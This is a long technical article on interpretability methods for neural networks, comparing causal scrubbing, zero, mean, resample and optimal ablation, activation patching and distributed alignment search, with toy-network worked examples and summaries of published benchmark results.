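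In the parentheses experiment, the broad hypothesis was that three attention heads passed the important information to the output. Two of them checked that the string opened correctly and had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also detailed how the first two heads got their information, 84% when it did so for the third head instead, and 72% when it did so for all three. More detailed hypotheses imply more swaps, which can expose more of their errors.

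The second experiment was about induction, in which a language model that has seen one word follow another predicts the second word when the first appears again. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored only 35%. Redwood raised the score to 86% by revising the account so that the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and the information can take additional routes.

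Nobody has established what score an explanation needs to count as good. Some months later, one of the authors commented under Redwood Research's post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, an author wrote that these results had led the group to stop working on interpretability. The review also gave three main reasons why few others had built on the method. It is awkward to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers don't focus much on checking whether their explanations are faithful. Both experiments used tiny models. Resampling has not become the standard since, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, relies on zero and mean ablation.

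### One source or several

Redwood uses one source for all the unimportant components that feed into a given node, and draws a new source for each node. If each component had its own source, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph, since an attention layer drawn as one box would get one source and the same layer drawn as twelve heads would get twelve. Redwood regards other ways of assigning sources as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Drawing more sources independently tests a more specific hypothesis because it allows more swaps.

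Allowing more swaps can raise the score rather than lower it. One false hypothesis about the toy network is that neither h nor g matters. If h and g share a source, the output is 2 or 7 regardless of the base, the loss is 12.5 and the score is 0%. If they have separate sources, the output is 2, 4, 5 or 7 with equal probability, the loss falls to 9.5 and the score rises to 24%, although the hypothesis is just as wrong. The score rises because |h| and g are normally large together or small together. Separate sources remove this correlation, so their sum varies less and large errors become rarer. Redwood lists this among the ways that scrubbing can give a false hypothesis too high a score.

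Geiger and colleagues' version differs from Redwood's here. Line 8 draws a new source for every unimportant connection. Line 9 then scrubs each unimportant component as well, whereas Redwood takes that component's value from an intact run. Taken literally, these lines give an attention head outside the hypothesis each word from a different text. The head's value may then be one that no real input produces, which undermines the argument for resampling. Drawing s once, before the loop, and using the ordinary value of G on s fixes this.

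### Why the draws are random

Chan and colleagues prove that their version of scrubbing removes as much structure as the hypothesis allows. They redraw the network as a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. An ordinary run uses the same input for every copy, while scrubbing uses different inputs. They first show that the values arriving together at any node of the high-level model have the same joint distribution as in ordinary runs. In the example with three numbers, the node for "either is greater than 3" receives "yes" from A and "no" from B as often as it normally would.

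Many ways of filling the copies have this property. The theorem is that scrubbing produces the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most unpredictable. The proof works backwards from the output, one node at a time. Let y be the value of the current node, x the values that feed into it, and z the values on the other branches reached so far. Since x determines y,

```
H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − I(x; z | y)
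```

where H is entropy and I(x; z | y) measures how much x and z reveal about each other once y is known. The first result fixes H(x) and H(y), and the previous step of the proof has already shown that H(y, z) is as large as possible. The last term can't be negative, so H(x, z) is largest when this term is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero because, once y is fixed, it draws x without regard to z.

If the hypothesis does not explain why two values are correlated, scrubbing destroys the correlation. But a hypothesis can also permit a more severe test than random resampling. For example, if g does not matter, we can always take it from an input with the opposite value of b. Every output in the toy network would then be off by 3, and the score would be 28% instead of 64%.

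Redwood proposes a related check, in which an adversary adds to the hypothesis whichever detail changes the result most. Here the adversary would add that g must come from an input with the same b. The score would rise to 100%, showing that the original hypothesis had left out an important detail.

### The high-level model only chooses the sources

In an interchange analysis, the researcher intervenes on both models. If a swap changes A from "yes" to "no", the high-level model predicts a new output, which the network has to match. In causal scrubbing, as Geiger and colleagues point out, the researcher never intervenes on the high-level model, which is used only in line 11, to determine which sources are eligible. Scrubbing therefore sets up no correspondence between interventions on the two models, and Geiger and colleagues describe it with the same three-variable model as any other ablation.

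They equate the performance that remains after scrubbing with the share of runs in which the outputs match. This differs from Redwood's loss recovered. Under the hypothesis that g does not matter, 50% of the toy network's outputs match, but the loss recovered is 64%. Their theory also allows a high-level model to match a network only approximately, and it lets the researcher choose how to compare the two, so it can accommodate either measure.

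A false hypothesis can get a high score just through the choice of sources. For example, suppose a network plays a game in which it sees a number and may guess one bit of a scrambled version of that number, which it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Declining to guess always earns 0. The network does best by guessing in easy rounds and declining in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if both kinds are equally common.

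Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. To scrub a hard round, the algorithm draws a source with the same supposed output. Half the time, the source is an easy round in which the network happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard round, and the network earns 10 points. Its average rises to about 2.6 because the algorithm chose the source using the correct answer, which was not available to the network.

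### False hypotheses that pass

A false hypothesis can also pass because the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others. For example, a network might be meant to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is −1 or 1, but always answer 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last entry, scrubbing resamples that entry. A quarter of the time this changes −1 to 1 and the error grows to 4, a quarter of the time it changes 1 to −1 and the error disappears, and otherwise the error stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the loss recovered is 100%, although half of the outputs have changed. This cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes, since swaps can't reduce a loss that is already as low as possible.

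One reply is to look at the loss on each input, which Redwood's researchers later began to do. In this example, lists ending in 1 now have an average error of 1, and lists ending in −1 have an average error of 3, so the problem is obvious. But an output that is 2 too high has the same loss as one 2 too low, so loss per input isn't a complete answer. Comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the intact ones would catch that difference too.

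Chan and colleagues decided against such a comparison because part of a model's behaviour may be noise. To pass, a hypothesis would have to explain that noise too, and even an untrained network with random weights would need a detailed explanation. Their choice makes sense for explaining why a model does well on average, but an average over inputs hides too much to show how the model reaches particular answers.

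Cancellation can also involve parts of the model that the hypothesis omits. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small includes heads that make the correct name less likely. On sentences where the rest of the circuit gets the answer right, these heads only hurt performance. If a hypothesis omits them, scrubbing can disrupt them, and the resulting gain in performance can hide the loss from another missing component.

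Scrubbing also can't distinguish two hypotheses that imply the same swaps. In the toy network, b is always −2 or 4, so "h stores b" and "h stores whether b is positive" group the inputs in the same way and get the same score. If the hypothesis is that one part of a network sorts a list, scrubbing can't show which sorting algorithm it uses. The usual remedy is to make the hypothesis more specific. If it assigns each step of one algorithm to its own part of the network, and the network uses a different algorithm, the swaps should damage the network's performance. This works only when the data contain inputs on which the steps differ. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at three exact positions and a certain surname after each. A dataset may contain only one such text, which leaves no other text to swap in.

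Chan and colleagues allow researchers to replace the network's graph with any other graph that computes the same function, for instance to split one activation into several parts. They describe this freedom as one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach, though their own experiments depend on it.

### When the source gives a wrong answer

A single source, or a set of sources that all lead to the same wrong answer, can push the network towards that answer, as happened with the sports circuit in Pythia.

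The toy network shows how much the choice of source can affect the score. If h always comes from an input with the opposite value of b, the output is 2 when it should be 7 and 7 when it should be 2, so the loss is 25 and the score is −100%. If h comes from a random source, half of the draws agree with the base and the score is 0%. The first score is lower only because the source was chosen using b, in a way that makes every answer wrong.

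Drawing sources at random from the whole dataset, as Redwood does, therefore prevents the worst of the problem. Mean ablation is an unreliable alternative. Fixing h at its mean of 1 makes the output 1 for every b. The correct answers are 2 and 7, so the errors are 1 and 6, which gives a loss of 18.5 and a score of −48%.

Redwood could also reply that the test is supposed to detect this harm. If substituting another input's value changes the answer, the activation was carrying information that mattered. This is how resampling revealed the model's reliance on M2 in the dropout example. The reply works for deciding whether a component matters, but it is less convincing for measuring how much, because the drop in performance combines the effect of losing the right information with the effect of using the wrong information.

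## The case for fitting the ablation to the question

Resampling suits a researcher who wants to know whether a behaviour depends on the information a component carries about the current input. A different ablation may suit other questions better. On this view, no ablation is right in general, and disagreements about which one to use are often about which question to ask.

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders defend this view in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, which found that the scores of published circuits depend heavily on the testing method. In their words, "the ablation determines the task". In the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has to work out that the next word should be a name and choose between the two names. If a researcher zero-ablates everything outside the circuit, the circuit has to do both. If the researcher instead replaces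 it with averages over similar sentences, those averages already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. The two ablations can therefore give different circuits without either circuit being a mistake.

Suppose we add a component c to the toy network that is 5 on every input, and the network adds c to its output. Zero-ablating c lowers every output by 5, while mean and resample ablation change nothing. So c affects the size of the output but not how the output varies with the input.

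### An exchange about what each ablation measures

Miller also posted a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. Jason Gross, who studies whether interpretability helps researchers prove facts about a model (AXRP podcast, *40*, 2025), replied that there is a correct ablation once the question is clear enough (*All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong). For example, he said, someone asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Miller agreed and said this was what the paper was meant to convey.

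Gross and Miller disagreed about mean ablation. Gross asked whether anyone would want it except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Miller answered that the two take the same compute, and that resampling pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. Gross then explained that he had meant averaging over resamples, which takes more compute. He regards that average as the real target, which both mean ablation and a single resample approximate.

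Averaging over sources answers part of Miller's objection, because no single wrong answer dominates. But it matters whether the researcher averages the outputs or the scores. If each run is scored separately, its score still includes a penalty for the false information it received. If the target is the average output, mean ablation is a biased estimate of it whenever the later layers are nonlinear, as the gap formula showed.

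Gross also pointed out that "mean ablation" doesn't specify which dataset to average over. An average over ordinary web text would not carry the information that a name comes next, so he expected it to work as well as zero ablation for finding the larger circuit. Miller accepted the correction. I prefer the web-text average for this purpose, because the result of zero ablation depends on how the network happens to store its values. But an average over web text would preserve a component like c, which is the same on all text, whereas zero ablation removes it, so "from scratch" can mean starting from ordinary text or from nothing, depending on the ablation.

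Another choice is whether to test a circuit at all word positions or only at specific ones. Gross wanted to treat this as part of choosing the reference data, but Miller replied that the positions specify where each connection in the circuit exists. Miller seems to be right, because a claim that a head matters only at the second name differs from a claim about the head at every position, whatever sentences one tests it on.

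*Circuit Condensation* (2026) limits its claim to match its ablation. It replaces connections outside a circuit with values from a corrupted prompt, and explicitly does not claim that the circuit would work with all other activity set to zero. This limit is needed because, under mean ablation, its circuits for completing docstrings (the descriptions programmers write inside code) scored 0.00 in two language models, though one in a third model still scored 0.92.

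### Ablating a circuit or everything else

Gross also suggested sorting experiments by what the researcher ablates. Ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. One can also start from a corrupted run and restore clean values, either everywhere except the circuit to test necessity or only in the circuit to test sufficiency. For worst-case claims, he proposed choosing the most damaging replacement values.

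Miller welcomed the connection to causality, but tests with the same name can give different results. In the toy network, suppose that a = 0, that b is 4 in the clean input and −2 in the corrupted input, and that the proposed circuit is h alone. The clean output is 7 and the corrupted output is 2.

| Experiment | Tests | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate h in the clean run | Necessity | 2 |
| Restore g in the corrupted run | Necessity | 5 |
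| Restore h in the corrupted run | Sufficiency | 7 |
| Ablate g in the clean run | Sufficiency | 4 |

Restoring g alone recovers 3 of the 5 points of difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, even though ablating h removes all 5, which suggests that h is indispensable. Similarly, ablating g while keeping h preserves only 2 points, even though restoring h recovers all 5.

The results differ because g depends on h. When the researcher intervenes on h, the network recomputes g, so the experiment measures the total effect of h. When the researcher fixes g, only the direct effect through |h| remains, which is 2 points. Gross also linked these pairs of experiments to direct and indirect effects. His labels fit the two sufficiency tests. For necessity, he called ablating the circuit the direct test and restoring the rest the indirect one, but in this example those labels are reversed.

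### What a patch can and cannot show

As a practical way to fit the method to the question, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between prompts over zero or mean ablation in most situations. A pair of prompts lets the researcher change one thing and control for others, but the result covers only what changed, as with the Louvre and Colosseum prompts.

The advice for the Mary and John task shows how much the choice of source matters. The clean sentence begins with "John and Mary" and later repeats "John", so the answer is "Mary".

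| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Alice, then John | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary, then Mary | The answer's identity and its position |
| Mary and John, then Mary | The answer's identity, with its position unchanged |
| John and Mary, then Alice | What depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob, then Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

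Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise hold in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the source input largely defines the task. They note that if the source replaces one name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes to the prompt, which narrow down what each component tracks. Small changes also make denoising more sensitive and noising less so, which helps because denoising tends to find too little and noising too much. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher should use a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle, noise all the components outside it, and check that the behaviour survives.

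They use an invented circuit to show how the direction of a patch affects which components it finds. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize", so the neuron acts as an AND gate. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and the representations of both words. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effects of the earlier components.

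Successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places through which all the needed information passes. It does not show that earlier components are irrelevant. Neither denoising nor noising shows that the circuit is the smallest possible, or that it works on prompts unlike those tested.

Backup heads, like those in GPT-2 small, can hide part of a component's effect when it is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, which would leave the original component's effect smaller but still detectable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backups by comparing a head's effect in the intact model with its effect when other heads are already ablated. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 at ranking the backup heads in GPT-2 small above other heads, while ablating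 single heads scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Both ranges cover the same four replacements: zero, a mean, a resample and random noise. For finding backups, it mattered more which other heads were already ablated than which replacement was used.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson agree that the question should determine the ablation, but they think that measuring a component's importance is one definite question. They ask for the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component, and derive four criteria from this:

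- Performance means the average loss relative to the full model's own predictions.
- The researcher changes only the component's value and leaves the rest of the model alone.
- The replacement carries no information about the current input.
- Among the replacements that meet these conditions, the one that does the least damage counts.

The third criterion restricts the choice to total ablations, such as zero, mean and resample ablation, and the fourth leads to a constant. Write M(x) for the model's output on x, M(x, a) for its output with the component set to a, and L for the loss. The best constant is

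```
a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]
```

where E averages over the inputs of the task. No formula gives a* in general, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whatever direction reduces the loss.

They argue for taking the minimum on the grounds that every total ablation removes all of the information, so if one does more damage than another, missing information cannot explain the difference. They attribute the excess damage to spoofing, in which they include leaving the model in a state it cannot handle.

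They illustrate this with a classifier that has two inputs with different labels and relies on a single component to tell them apart. A model that had lost the component's information should give each label probability one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Patching in the value from the other input instead makes the model certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

In the toy network, with a = 0, the intact output is 2 or 7 equally often. Measuring the loss as squared error gives:

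| Ablation of h | Output | Expected squared error | Excess over the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26.5 | 20.25 |
| Mean | 1 | 18.5 | 12.25 |
| Resample | 2 or 7 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Best constant | 4.5 | 6.25 | 0 |

The best guess of the output without knowing b is 4.5, the average of 2 and 7. The error of 6.25 is therefore due entirely to losing the information about b. Half of the error from resampling, and more than three quarters of the error from zero ablation, comes from something else.

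Two values of h produce the output of 4.5. One is 2.75, which gives 2.75 + 1.75, and the other is −4.5, which gives 4.5 + 0. No input gives h either value. The two values also leave g in different states, 1.75 and 0, so the method gives a definite measure of how much h matters but doesn't determine what the network would do without it.

Resampling also gives an error of 6.25 here if the researcher averages the outputs before scoring, as Gross's target would suggest. The outputs are 2 and 7, which average to 4.5. This method needs many runs, but it doesn't require fitting a constant or setting h to a value it never takes. In the two-label classifier, it would also give each label a probability of one half.

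### Results on two circuits

Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary and John task and on Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Researchers had already worked out the circuits for both tasks by hand.

One alternative to optimal ablation was counterfactual ablation, which patches from a corrupted copy of the prompt. For Greater-Than, the counterfactual prompt changes the last two digits of the first year to "01", which makes any later year acceptable. In the Mary and John task, optimal ablation's importance ranking of single components was the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

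Counterfactual prompts are not always available. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", so every word after "not" is one position later, and patching between the two would mix up unrelated words. Resampling from random prompts has the same problem. It did relatively little damage on Greater-Than, where every sentence follows one template, and much more on the Mary and John sentences, which follow several. Optimal ablation can use the same constant at every position, so it does not need matching prompts.

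For whole circuits, Li and Janson represented the network as 32,491 connections and searched for small sets that preserve its predictions. With circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, ablating the rest with optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Optimal ablation also gave by far the lowest losses of the four methods on the Greater-Than task.

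Li and Janson also compared the circuits researchers had found by hand with the best ones their own search found. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower on the Mary and John task and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits with fewer connections whose losses were 84–85% lower on the first task and 70–84% lower on the second. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as support for their method, since people who understood the mechanism had chosen the original circuits carefully. But fitted constants could also narrow the gap by compensating for connections a circuit leaves out, which would make the choice of connections matter less.

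Later tests have been less favourable to optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with counterfactual ablation beat those discovered with mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same. This evidence against optimal ablation is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark tests every circuit by patching in counterfactual values, which favours circuits discovered in the same way. It also used a simplified version of the method that fitted the constants separately from the choice of circuit, whereas Li and Janson had fitted the two together. Optimal ablation has not become the default either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists it among the alternatives to zero ablation but does not use it.

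### Measuring importance or repairing the model

The main worry about optimal ablation is that choosing the least damaging constant may repair the model. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to removing it and changing the next layer's biases, the fixed numbers that layer adds to its inputs. Zero ablation leaves the biases alone, while optimal ablation chooses the ones that best make up for the neuron's removal. Li and Janson's second criterion forbids changing the rest of the model, but optimal ablation has the same effect as changing these biases.

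This repair is harmless in the toy network because the constant only moves the output to the best available guess and cannot recover the missing information about b. It could be misleading in a network with redundancy. In Chan and colleagues' dropout example, optimal ablation would favour a constant that makes the model switch from M2 to M3, which would hide the model's normal reliance on M2, as zero ablation does.

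Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy wastes capacity. This argument is not very reassuring for the Mary and John task, given the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Ablating more of the model also creates more scope for repair. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads that output 64 numbers each and 12 MLP blocks that output 768 each, so ablating them all means fitting more than 18,000 numbers. These numbers can't depend on the current prompt, but together they can give the remaining components information about the task, such as that the next word is a name.

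A poor score under optimal ablation is therefore more informative than a good one. If a circuit fails even with the best constants, no other total ablation of the same parts can make it succeed, though gradient descent might have missed the best constants. If the circuit succeeds, its components can support the behaviour when the ablated parts are set to suitable constants, but the researcher still has to find out whether the intact model uses those components that way.

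## Does it matter if a replacement value never occurs in the network?

Zero, mean and optimal ablation often set a component to a value that no input produces. Redwood Research objected that later layers may not produce sensible outputs from such a value, whereas Li and Janson accept it if it increases the model's loss the least.

The theory of causal abstraction gives a definite reason to prefer realised values, meaning values that some input produces in the unmodified network. The experimental evidence is less clear. Interchange interventions can also put a network into states it never reaches without intervention, and some of these states are harmless.

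### Why the theory needs realised values

To compare a network with a high-level model, a researcher has to translate activations into values of high-level variables. Geiger and colleagues build this translation from ordinary runs. Suppose the researcher has assigned some part of the network to a high-level variable Y. The translation π of a value z of that part is then:

```
π(z) = the value Y has on input x,   if some input x gives the part the value z
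       undefined,                    if no input does
```

The rule can also fail for values that do occur in the network. If two inputs give the part the same value but give Y different values, no consistent translation exists, so the high-level model is wrong about that part.

Suppose we explain the toy network by saying that h stores whether b is positive, and that the output is a + 7 if it is and a + 2 if it isn't. Then h = 4 means "yes" and h = −2 means "no", and every interchange intervention on h gives the predicted output. Mean ablation sets h to 1, a value the explanation gives no meaning. We could call it "yes" because 1 is positive, but we couldn't choose by the nearest realised value, because 1 is exactly halfway between −2 and 4. With a = 0, the explanation predicts 7 for "yes" and 2 for "no", but the network outputs 1. Neither prediction is right, but this doesn't show a mistake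 in the explanation, which covers only the values h can take and is correct for both of them.

Nobody can apply this rule exactly in a large network. An attention head hardly ever gives exactly the same output twice, and a mean could be very close to a value that some untested input produces. The rule doesn't account for values that nearly occur, so in practice researchers measure how far an activation is from the usual ones.

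Geiger and colleagues also distinguish finding out how a network reasons from finding out how to control it. Their example of control is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation to push the output in some direction. Steering can work even on an activation that is the same for every input, such as the component c that always adds 5 to the toy network's output. Setting c to 100 would raise every output by 95, even though patching c from another input changes nothing. A researcher can therefore use c to control the output even though c carries no information about the input. Geiger and colleagues argue that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but not the reverse. By this standard, zero-ablating c is more like steering than patching.

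### Realised values in combinations that never occur

An interchange intervention guarantees only that some input produces each replacement value individually. For example, with b = 4 in the toy network, a path patch that sends h = −2 only to g results in g = 0 and h = 4, a combination that no input produces. The translation rule allows this because it applies to each part separately, and each of the two values occurs on some input.

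The experiment is partly meant to create combinations of values that never occur on ordinary inputs. In an explanation with separate variables for h and g, the output is a plus the size of h plus g. This explanation correctly predicts 4 + 0 = 4 for the path patch when a = 0. It has a high-level counterpart for this unusual state, but none for h = 1. The simpler explanation, with only "yes" and "no", makes no prediction. The two explanations always agree on ordinary inputs, so only an unusual combination can show that h contributes in two ways. Banning such combinations would make it impossible to test correlated parts separately.

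Unusual combinations are also hard to avoid. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove geometrically that some patch will leave the region that a class's activations usually fill, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates, because a box contains every combination of the individual values. For example, suppose that the activations for one class of inputs are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Patching the first number from a source at (r, 0) into a base at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

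Replacing every activation at a layer with its value from the source run avoids the problem, because the rest of the run is then identical to the source run. But this shows only that the information passes through that layer, which the researcher already knew. The more precisely an experiment isolates one part of the network, the more likely it is to create a combination of activations that never occurs in a normal run.

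Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching from another prompt partly because they expect it to disturb a model less than zero or mean ablation does. The same consideration counts against Gaussian noise, since a noisy embedding usually belongs to no word, whereas swapping one word for another gives the model a real word's embedding. Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Grant and colleagues cite the attention patterns they saw under noise as early, indirect evidence that noisy runs differ from normal ones.

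### Patching a direction instead of a component

The risk is greater when researchers patch a direction that may combine many neurons in an activation. The best-known method of this kind, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until swapping the values along it gives the outputs that a high-level model predicts.

An invented network shows how such a patch can mislead. One of its activations is a pair of numbers, (p, q), and another component, w, supplies the real answer:

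```
p = w = −1 on "no" inputs, 1 on "yes" inputs
q = 0 on every input
output = w + 2q
```

Suppose a network outputs w + 2q, where w is −1 on "no" inputs and 1 on "yes" inputs, and q is 0 on both. A third value, p, always equals w, but nothing downstream reads it. Take a "no" input as the base and a "yes" input as the source, and patch the activation (p, q) along the diagonal, where p and q rise together. The two inputs differ by 2 in p and not at all in q, so the patch adds 1 to each. This makes p 0 and q 1, and the output changes from −1 to 1, exactly the source's output. The patch seems to show that this activation carries the answer, but without the patch q is always 0, and the network computes its answer from w alone.

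This is still an interchange intervention, because the source input produces the inserted value along the diagonal. Patching p or q alone would not have changed the output, because p has no effect on it and q is the same for every input. The diagonal patch changes the output by using the variation in p to move q.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. The two positions are compatible, since a constructed example proves that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. To measure that, researchers need a way to tell which successful patches used a normally inactive pathway.

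### Harmless and misleading departures

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from their usual distribution. They tested DAS, mean-difference patching, and replacement with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two classes' average activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. For all three methods, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other. Grant and colleagues caution that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

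A replacement value that never occurs in the network is harmless for many purposes if the difference it introduces doesn't affect later computation. For example, if W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, adding v to the layer's input doesn't change the result. Similarly, if a later step depends only on whether a number is positive, changing 4 to 1 makes no difference, even if 1 never occurs.

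For a misleading departure, Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four activations, x₁ to x₄, and three units:

```
unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)
score  = unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3
```

A positive score means class A. Each class has two possible activations. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

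| State | Activations | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

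Both patched activations count as class A. The first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. The second patch starts from an activation that never occurs, but it gives the three units exactly the values they have for the first class A input, so the rest of the computation is normal.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving such activations back into the region between the natural class-A activations. The score is then no longer positive, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused the original effect. The last row of the table, which is not in their paper, gives a reason to doubt this. Both patched activations move to the average of the two A's, which the network doesn't classify as A either, so the correction removes the second patch's success as well as the first's. An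 average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, as with mean ablation.

A misleading departure may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. After the first patch, any context value above 0.75 produces C, but without the patch no value below 1 does. A researcher who tested only low values would see nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts, though nobody can test every context.

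They also added a penalty to DAS that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with matching variable values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a simulated task, two versions of DAS reached 99.7% and 99.9% accuracy, but the average departure from natural activations was more than four times larger in the 99.7% version. Larger departures were also associated with lower accuracy on a part of the task not used in training. High accuracy under interchange interventions is therefore weak evidence that the activations stayed normal.

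### Tests where the true circuit is known

Networks whose mechanism is known in advance make it easier to test whether unrealised values lead to wrong conclusions. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to follow given algorithms, such as detecting spam keywords or removing repeated words. During training, they applied matching interchange interventions to the transformer and the algorithm and penalised differences between the two outputs. They also swapped activations outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the transformer's output.

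They then ablated one component at a time in 16 of these models and recorded how often the output changed. Under both resample and mean ablation, ablating a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and in most models it changed none. Under zero ablation, half of the models had at least one component outside the circuit that affected the output. The worst case was a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, where the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time and one changed it every time. In the spam detector, zero-ablating the circuit had no effect, while zero-ablating a component outside it changed up to 10% of outputs.

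This is weaker evidence against zero ablation than it looks, because the training favours resampling. Gupta and colleagues had trained the models until swaps outside the circuit left the output unchanged, so resampling could hardly fail. The training also allows components outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, as c does in the toy network. Zero ablation removes that constant, which the network may need. Gupta and colleagues concede that the intended circuits may not be entirely accurate. The good result for mean ablation is more informative, because the training did not use means.

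Mean ablation did worse when Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit at once. Its accuracy averaged about 86% on the 14 classification tasks, compared with 80% for zero ablation, and fell to 63% on one of them. On a task that computes a fraction, no outputs were within 0.05 of the correct value under mean ablation, compared with 13% under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues attribute such losses to the unusual states that many simultaneous ablations create. Another possible cause is that these models were trained with only one outside component swapped at a time, which didn't ensure that the circuit would work with all of them replaced.

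### Planting a hidden pathway

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this more directly by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway unit fires only if a signal exceeds the highest level it reaches on any of the test prompts, so the unpatched model behaves exactly as before. When a patch succeeded, they switched the pathways off. If the patch's effect disappeared, they labeled it as having given the right answer through the wrong mechanism. The experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions on subject–verb agreement and on the choice between "he" and "she".

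A large distance between the patched activation and natural ones was a poor warning sign that a patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning the misleading patches were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine patches were. This is probably because a small change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

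Liu and Chen got better results by examining neurons downstream of the patch. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, records the range of each later neuron's activation on natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the patched run with these neurons held inside their ranges and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. When the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. Some of this success follows from the test's design, because for one kind of pathway, holding the neurons in range amounts to switching the pathway off.

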